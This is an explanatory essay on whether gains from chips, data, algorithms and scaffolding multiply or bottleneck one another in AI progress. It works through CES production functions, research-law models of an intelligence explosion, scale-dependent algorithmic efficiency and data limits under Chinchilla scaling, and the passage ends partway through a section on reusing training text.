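# Whether Improvements in Hardware, Data, Algorithms and Scaffolding Compound or Hold Each Other Back in AI Progress

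## The sources of AI progress and the ways they can combine

AI developers improve their systems by buying more and faster chips, gathering or generating more training data, finding training methods that get more out of each chip, and writing better software around the finished model. Researchers disagree about how these four sources of progress (hardware, data, algorithms and scaffolding) interact. If their gains multiply, moderate progress in each produces very fast progress overall, but if the slowest source limits the rest, a breakthrough in another helps little until the slowest catches up.

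The disagreement matters more than it did a few years ago, because AI has begun to speed up some parts of AI development much more than others. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately. But new chips still require manufacturing and construction that take years.

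### Four channels, and three uses for chips

Hardware means both the number of chips and the speed of each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training datasets have grown an average of 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions.

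Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. One way to measure it is by the training time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms alone cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

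Scaffolding is the software around a trained model, including tools, memory, prompts, search and coordination among several copies. A bare language model only returns text, but with a terminal, a file editor and a loop that feeds test results back to it, the same model can repair a broken program without further training. Chan and colleagues describe a more ambitious pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

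The channels overlap. Developers now make some of their training data by running models, so hardware is also a source of data. Many authors also group channels together. Chan and colleagues, for example, use "software" to mean everything except the chips, including data, algorithms and code.

Chips, in turn, have three quite different uses. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, usually at smaller scale, before anyone commits to such a run. Inference compute runs the finished model, either for customers or for research inside the company. The final training run gets most of the public attention, but it is a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share of research and development compute spending at 9.6% for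 OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat higher.)

Inference is a large expense too. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion on research and development. It is much less clear how much inference compute is used for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on its share of research budgets, though they quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A company can move many of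 its chips from one use to another, so a shortage of experimental compute depends partly on how the company chooses to allocate them.

### Performance today and research for tomorrow

Arguments about bottlenecks often conflate two questions. One, about performance, is what a model can do given certain chips, data, algorithms and scaffolding. The other, about research, is how quickly better algorithms arrive given certain researchers, AI assistants and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues give each question its own production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. In the first function, algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data produce AI capabilities. In the second, human labour, AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute produce improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

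Hardware appears in both formulas, and I suspect that is where most of the confusion starts.

Suppose a lab that cannot get more chips finds a training method ten times as efficient as its old one. One question, about performance, is whether the method improves the lab's models as much as ten times the chips would have. Another, about research, is whether the lab could have found the method without more chips to test it on. The answers can differ, since better algorithms might multiply the value of every chip while the search for them stalls for lack of experiments.

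### Product, minimum and the formula between them

The product is the most optimistic of the common rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to performance, multiplying the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get growth in effective compute (physical compute times A) of about tenfold a year. The compute in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, which leaves 2.5-fold for algorithms, the same rate as the GPT-2 yardstick gives. Under a product, doubling A doubles effective compute regardless of the number of chips.

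Models of research also use products, usually with exponents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which covers technology in general, raises cognitive inputs to one power and physical inputs to another, then multiplies the results. The two powers add up to 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, while doubling only one, if its exponent is one half, multiplies research effort by about 1.41. Increasing one input alone has diminishing returns, but it always adds some research effort.

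The most pessimistic case is the minimum rule, Y = min(K, L), in which output equals whichever input is scarcer. It applies if every experiment takes a fixed amount of chip time and a fixed number of researcher hours, because extra researchers without extra chips then run no extra experiments.

Most real cases probably fall somewhere between, and one formula covers the whole range. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* (2016) traces it to a 1961 paper on capital and labour by Kenneth Arrow and co-authors:

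Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K and L are the two inputs, for example experimental compute and research labour, each measured in units that make today's amount equal to 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of K. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. Authors often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chip time, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, because it assumes that σ stays the same whatever the ratio of K to L.

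As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula turns into the product K^a·L^(1−a). As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the formula turns into the minimum rule. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are complements.

Complements have a ceiling. Fix K at 1, and the formula becomes Y = [a + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). With ρ negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero as L grows, and the bracket shrinks toward a. Output therefore approaches

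a^(1/ρ)

and never passes it. Since a is below 1 and the exponent is negative, this is a finite number greater than 1. For equal weights (a = 0.5) and σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43 and the ceiling is about 5. An unlimited supply of researchers, with compute fixed, would raise output fivefold and no more.

The table gives the factor by which output rises when L alone grows, again with equal weights.

| Growth in L, with K fixed | Minimum rule (σ = 0) | σ = 0.7 | Product (σ = 1) | σ = 2 |
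|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 4.5 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1 | 5.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When L doubles, the last three columns are nearly the same, and no data on AI companies are good enough to tell 1.38 from 1.41. Doubling K and L together doubles output under every rule, including the minimum, so it can't distinguish the rules at all. When L alone grows a thousandfold, output grows by a factor of 1, 4.5 or 32, depending on the rule. The gap between σ = 0.7 and the product widens because of the elasticity of output with respect to L, which is the percentage gain in output from 1% more L. It starts at 0.5 in both cases and stays there under the product, but with σ = 0.7 it falls to about 0.05 by the time L has grown a thousandfold.

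It is hard to tell from history whether these sources of progress compound or hold each other back, because they have mostly grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, close to the growth in chips. Estimates from other industries have a similar weakness. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could accelerate its own progress with no new chips, the ratio of labour to capital behind such estimates typically varies only about twofold. Automating research would change the ratio of labour to chips far more. Chan and colleagues calculate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands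 of people such companies now employ.

Small changes in ρ also move the ceiling a great deal. With equal weights, the ceiling in Forethought's table is 2 at ρ = −1, 4 at −0.5, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. The note treats a, the weight on the fixed input, as less important and keeps it at 0.5 throughout. That seems hasty, because at σ = 0.7 the ceiling is about 215 if a is 0.1 and about 1.3 if a is 0.9. Company budgets offer some guidance on the weight. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of output with respect to that input. At today's amounts, that elasticity is the input's weight in the formula. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' pay. If all the rest were compute, a would be two thirds, and the ceiling at σ = 0.7 would be 2.6 instead of 5.

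Treating σ as constant is a simplification. *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation* objects to it in models of energy, where replacing one technology with another tends to get easier as the new one spreads. Forethought similarly argues that a lab that gained a large number of AI researchers would at first run short of compute, then reorganise its work to rely more on their labour. If that is right, σ measured over a year or two understates σ over a longer period. The evidence on σ for AI research is so thin that two estimates from the same data fall on opposite sides of 1.

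### The law of research progress

The combination rules give the amount of research effort that a set of inputs yields. Turning effort into progress takes a second formula. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe its later use for computer hardware, farming, medicine and software:

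dA/dt = δR^λ·A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency, A, improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δR^λ·A^(−β), which is easier to reason with.

The exponent λ stands for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. At λ = 0.5, it multiplies the pace by only 1.41, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can sustain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size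 and the amount of training data.

If β is positive and research effort stays constant, growth in A slows down. Keeping growth steady requires ever more effort, and the ratio r = λ/β determines how much. Erdil and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort, a term they take from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so at r = 0.5 a lab has to quadruple its research effort each time A doubles. The law also implies that when effort grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of A.

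One weakness of the law is that R is a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading figures.

### When the research feeds itself

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass humans in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that the explosion might not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop of machines designing better machines runs into a bottleneck.

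The research law makes the first half of that reply exact. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of inference compute, and let A measure how cheaply a model of given ability runs. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can support, so R = kA for some constant k. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Chan and colleagues both make this substitution. The law becomes

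dA/dt = δk^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and the proportional growth rate becomes δk^λ·A^(λ−β). This rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, only if r exceeds 1.

If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2 and each doubling of A takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6, and infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. With the values swapped, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5 and the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months. Progress then continues without end but keeps slowing. When r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

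Ord takes models like the one behind the 41-month figure to describe a stretch of rapid growth before some limit sets in, and doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. The model also assumes that research effort, R, rises in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable" if A measures savings in training rather than in running a model, because progress then yields more capable researchers rather than more of them.

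Bottlenecks can arise when R depends on experimental compute as well as on AI labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put the CES formula inside the research law, keep all compute fixed, and work out when growth becomes explosive. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ equals 1, labour's effect is scaled by its weight, so r has to exceed 1/(1−a). With equal weights, that threshold is 2, twice as high, even though R is then a product of labour and compute and has no ceiling. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, above the first threshold but below the second.

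If σ is below 1, research effort reaches its limit while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth must eventually slow. The only exception is a negative β, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers working at a constant level of effort would then be enough to cause an explosion.

Growth can still accelerate temporarily when σ is below 1. It speeds up as long as r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour exceeds 1. With σ = 0.7, equal weights, a generous r of 3 (λ = 0.9, β = 0.3), and AI labour initially equal to the human labour it replaces, growth speeds up until A has risen about fivefold, peaks about 13% above its initial rate, and then declines. A sudden influx of AI researchers would have a larger effect than this feedback. At the same values, a thousandfold increase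 in research labour would immediately raise the pace of progress almost fourfold, but the gain would then fade as ideas became harder to find.

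## Whether better algorithms multiply the value of more compute

The usual accounting of AI progress treats a more efficient algorithm as equivalent to a larger supply of chips. If C is a model's capability, T the compute that went into training it, and F some increasing function, then

C = F(A·T)

Capability then depends only on the product A·T, which is effective compute.

Nobody can observe A directly. Researchers infer it as a residual, much as economists infer productivity growth from the part of output growth that capital and labour fail to explain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. Their equation is

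growth of C = ε × (growth of A + growth of T)

where ε is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute and the growth rates are logarithmic. Dividing the growth of C by ε and subtracting the growth of T leaves the growth of A.

Suppose that compute and algorithmic efficiency (A) both triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At ε = 0.45, close to the value Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 9^0.45, or about 2.7. An outside observer who knows only that growth and the tripling of compute can calculate that compute alone would have had to grow ninefold, then divide by 3 to conclude correctly that A tripled. But this requires the right value of ε. An observer who assumed 0.35 would conclude that A grew 5.6-fold, and one who assumed 0.6 would conclude that it grew 1.7-fold. The estimate of A also includes anything else that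 raises scores without using more compute, such as better training data.

### How fast A has grown

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They gathered 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, along with each model's loss, its average error at predicting the next piece of text. A scaling law relates the loss to the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training text D:

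loss = b/N^p + c/D^q

with b, c, p and q fitted to the data. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a newer model gets more out of each parameter and each word. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of A. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means that A grew almost threefold a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that is a 22,000-fold gain, compared with roughly a million-fold increase in physical compute. The paper also warns that no pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000, or even of 10,000.

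Whitfill and colleagues' residual is 3.5-fold a year. It covers more than the older figure because time horizons also reflect post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), whose writer also co-led the 2024 paper, reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training. The highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

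| Source | What it covers | Method | Growth in A per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time trend | About 3-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 64 on updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Pretraining and some post-training, 2019–2025 | Residual from time horizons | 3.5-fold (95% interval 2 to 37) |
| Epoch AI | All training | Judgement based on published estimates | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
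| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | Line through the cheapest models at each level | 16- to 60-fold |

The intervals are so wide that estimates of 3 and 10 are compatible. The estimates also measure different things. A small model can learn from the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This cuts the compute a follower needs without helping anyone train a better frontier model, so a catch-up rate is a poor guide to A at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of 3- to 4-fold a year agree by accident, since two concern the cost of training and one the cost of running a model. Ho and colleagues also assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given date. Epoch AI concedes that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

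A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain, yet their designs are broadly similar. Better data could explain part of the gap. The product A·T could also be the wrong formula.

### Parallel curves and steeper ones

Under the product rule, a better algorithm shifts the curve of capability against the logarithm of training compute to the left by the same distance everywhere, so the curves for different algorithms are parallel. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained by the same methods. After they allowed each family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon.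 Correcting for models trained on an inefficient amount of data raised this to 95%.

This is a fairly weak test, because both families date from 2024 and use the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. An older design might well have a different slope. The historical data can't settle the question either, because when Ho and colleagues let the slope change over time, their model predicted held-out results about as well as the version with parallel curves.

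Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training old and new designs side by side. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one modern component for an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Starting from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they found that:

- the modern way of rescaling signals between layers saves a factor of 1.87;
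- the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, saves 1.67 over a simpler method;
- newer ways of encoding word order save 1.44;
- a newer activation function saves 1.17;
- the choice of learning-rate schedule makes a difference of less than 5%.

Together, the tested changes, including the move to the Transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain at this size. Adding other papers' estimates for the components that could not be tested brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

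They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that led language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. As training compute T increased, the removable part of the loss fell in proportion to T^−0.093 for the Transformer and T^−0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute T. The Transformer's advantage grows as T^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute.

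So one invention from 2017, the Transformer, can look like a steady stream of inventions. As developers used more compute, its lead over the LSTM grew, and anyone measuring efficiency against the LSTM recorded further algorithmic progress each year. Refinements made after 2017 gave an advantage that grew little with compute. A Transformer with several components returned to their early form had a slope of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's.

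Another gain that grew with scale came from correcting an influential 2020 formula for dividing compute between model size and training text. The formula put too much compute into model size, which wasted little at the scales where it was tested but a lot as budgets grew. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 by 2023 if developers had really been following the formula, though it is unclear how many were.

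Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM at a typical 2023 budget of about 10^22 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain when it is counted in doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law.

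The 3,360 figure depends heavily on extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the figure is for a budget more than ten thousand times larger. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Gundlach and colleagues had put the total at 6,930. Better tuning might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The claim that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable, because it held for every variation of the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

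It may even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with a fixed factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which that factor grows with compute, though they disagree widely on its size, with one estimating 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20 at 10^20.

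If this is right, A is no longer a single number. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained on more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecast that applied the 63% rate to a lab with a fixed stock of chips would predict progress that requires more chips.

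### Whether separate improvements stack

The product rule is also the usual assumption about individual innovations, so one that saves a factor of 2 and another that saves a factor of 3 should together save a factor of 6. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of their modern Transformer to early versions at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate ablation results predicts a 3.55-fold loss. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The two findings are not independent, because 21.7 is just 3.55 multiplied by about 6 for the change of architecture.

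Given the design of the experiment, this result suggests that the innovations complement each other rather than get in each other's way. Each ablation removes one component from a model that still has all the other modern ones. If removing components one at a time does more total damage than removing them together, each must be worth more when the others are present. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. If the components are complements, adding a single modern one to an old model would improve it less than the ablations suggest.

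How far the results fall short of the product is less certain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs instead, they got 2.7, much closer to 3.55.

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer history of improvements that build on one another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as a small-scale version of pretraining. Contestants train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since June 2024, the record has fallen from 45 minutes to under 3, a speedup of more than fifteenfold on the same hardware. Each record builds on the one before, so a change can set a new record only if it still helps after all the earlier changes.

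That is good evidence that many training improvements can stack. It is weaker evidence about whether a randomly chosen pair would, because contestants discard whatever fails to combine. Some of the gain comes from keeping the chips busier, which shortens training time without reducing the number of operations. Progress has also become expensive. METR (2026) estimated in July that a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents, credited with four of the records by April 2026, find cheap improvements quickly, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains level off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

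Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) tests whether gains from better training recipes and better data multiply. It combined recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better recipes alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better datasets alone by a factor of 12. If these gains multiplied, the two together would reduce it by a factor of 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

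The paper nevertheless describes the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both statements can be true, because independent effects on a test score translate into a product of compute savings only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and multiple-choice scores may not. The grid also had only one training run per combination. The result probably does show that recipes and datasets each still help when combined, but I would not put much weight on 15 as a measure of how far their gains fall short of multiplying.

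### Algorithms that wait for compute

Gains that grow with scale have an awkward consequence for AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it by setting the simplest version of the product rule, C = A·T, against an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T)·T

In this case, better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T, with both measured in comparable units. Once A passes T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. The table shows a lab that starts with A and T both at 10 and then automates its research.

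| Step | A | T | C = A·T | C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Automated research raises A a hundredfold | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Compute grows tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute grows tenfold again | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Under the alternative rule, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms has no effect on capability until compute increases. It does make each new chip more valuable, because each tenfold increase in compute then raises capability a hundredfold until T catches up with A.

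As with the combination rules, observing growth in both inputs at once is not enough to distinguish these formulas. If A and T start equal and both triple every year, capability grows ninefold a year under either formula, and algorithms account for a factor of three in each. The formulas would give different results in a software intelligence explosion, where algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed.

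The strict minimum is too severe as a description of the past, because algorithms did help at fixed compute. Working from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that the algorithms behind a 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have delivered a 155-fold gain if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. But almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, and without it the doubling time would be far longer.

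This matters for forecasts because researchers often measure the effect of compute, for which there is plenty of data, and use the same number for algorithms. The product rule allows this because it makes a 1% rise in A worth exactly as much as a 1% rise in T. Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut in their calibration and point out that scale-dependent progress would break the equality. In the second row of the table, the elasticity of capability is 2 with respect to compute and zero with respect to A, so a forecast that used 2 for both would predict rapid progress from better algorithms when there was none.

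Scale dependence may also make good algorithms harder to discover. An innovation that cuts compute needs by a factor of 1,000 at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers who can't run large experiments may pass over it. Forethought is more hopeful about progress at fixed compute, because it thinks each new level of compute may make more algorithms worth finding. If so, a lab limited to 10^32 FLOP per training run might have much more left to find than one limited to 10^27, and the slow historical rate of progress at 10^18 would be a poor basis for predicting progress at either level.

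Cunningham and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the whole pattern. Because compute was growing, researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale and had little reason to look for ones that help only on a fixed budget. Economists call this directed technical change, in which inventors focus on making use of whatever resource is becoming cheaper. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to getting more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent, and rapid progress could continue.

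We can separate these explanations by watching researchers whose compute does not grow. If scale dependence is a property of neural networks, their progress should fade once they have used up the improvements available at their scale. If it reflects incentives, they should keep finding improvements, many of which should lose value on larger models. Some signs point to the second pattern. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps at small scale but stops helping with enough compute. The NanoGPT record kept falling on fixed hardware, though the contestants could borrow ideas from labs with far larger budgets. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

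A proper test would measure each improvement that compute-limited groups found over several years across a wide range of training budgets, well beyond the 10^18 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues reached. It would also have to track which ideas came from larger labs, since a group that gets its best algorithms from them is not really doing research on a fixed compute budget.

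## When data limits what compute and algorithms can deliver

A developer can use extra training compute for a larger model or for more training text, and the best results come from increasing both. Anyone who forecasts progress from effective compute alone, meaning compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is therefore assuming that the extra text exists.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how the two should grow together. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and fitted a formula to the results:

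loss = E + b/N^p + c/D^q

This is the scaling law from the previous section, with the training text D counted in tokens and a constant E added. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The term b/N^p is the extra error from the model's finite size, and c/D^q is the extra error from the finite amount of training text. These two errors add, so shrinking one doesn't change the other. With D fixed, even an arbitrarily large model can't get below E + c/D^q.

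### What a larger model can't fix

The published constants are E = 1.69, b = 406.4, c = 410.7, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. Rounding noticeably changes the results, so the table uses the more precise values that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found in the original paper's source files (E = 1.6934, p = 0.3392, q = 0.2849). The starting point is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their formula.

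| Change from Chinchilla | Training compute | Error from model size | Error from data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Model 10× | 10× | 0.039 | 0.142 | 1.875 |
| Model 100× | 100× | 0.018 | 0.142 | 1.854 |
| Model infinitely large | Unlimited | 0 | 0.142 | 1.836 |
| Model and data 3.2× each | 10× | 0.058 | 0.102 | 1.854 |
| Model and data 10× each | 100× | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
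| Model and data 100× each | 10,000× | 0.018 | 0.038 | 1.750 |

Making a model 100 times larger than Chinchilla and training it on the same text gives the same loss as making the model and data each 3.2 times larger, but takes ten times as much compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on that text would do no better than one 4.7 times Chinchilla's size with 4.7 times its data, which would need only about 22 times Chinchilla's compute.

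The position of the floor is uncertain. The replication attempt, using 240 of the original data points, estimated c at 2,085 instead of 410.7, with a standard error of 1,293. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports similar refitted constants and finds that more flexible statistical methods fit the data better than the formula does. With that paper's constants, an infinitely large model would remove about half of Chinchilla's avoidable error (everything above E), compared with 37% in the table, so data would still limit the gain from a larger model.

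If p and q are equal, model size and data combine in the formula exactly as CES inputs do, with ρ = −p. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) set the exponents equal in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and obtained 0.353, which makes σ about 0.74. Because σ is below 1, model size and data are complements.

Better algorithms can reduce either term. An algorithm that makes each parameter more useful acts like a larger N, so it still can't push the loss below the floor set by limited data. Learning more from each token lowers that floor, because it acts like a larger D. Whether data will hold back algorithmic progress depends largely on which of these kinds of improvement researchers can find.

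### How much text is left

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Estimates of when developers will run short of text differ by several years. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training datasets would match the whole stock of public human-written text in 2026. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (Yao, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives Epoch AI's range as 2026 to 2032. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

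The exact size of the stock of text has little effect on when a shortage begins. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers split it evenly between model size and data, they need twice as much text every year. A stock ten times larger than expected would then postpone the shortage by only a little more than three years.

Some of the new text is also less useful. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch. The shortage is worse in some languages. According to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

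### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the data are nearly as good as new text, but that the gains shrink rapidly after that. Their formula implied that further repetition would do no harm. Kim and colleagues found that it does harm the model by causing overfitting, in which the model begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

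Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With the standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75. They then made two changes:

- They increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models now did better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.
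- They trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. With both the number of models and their size going to infinity, the estimated loss was 3.17.

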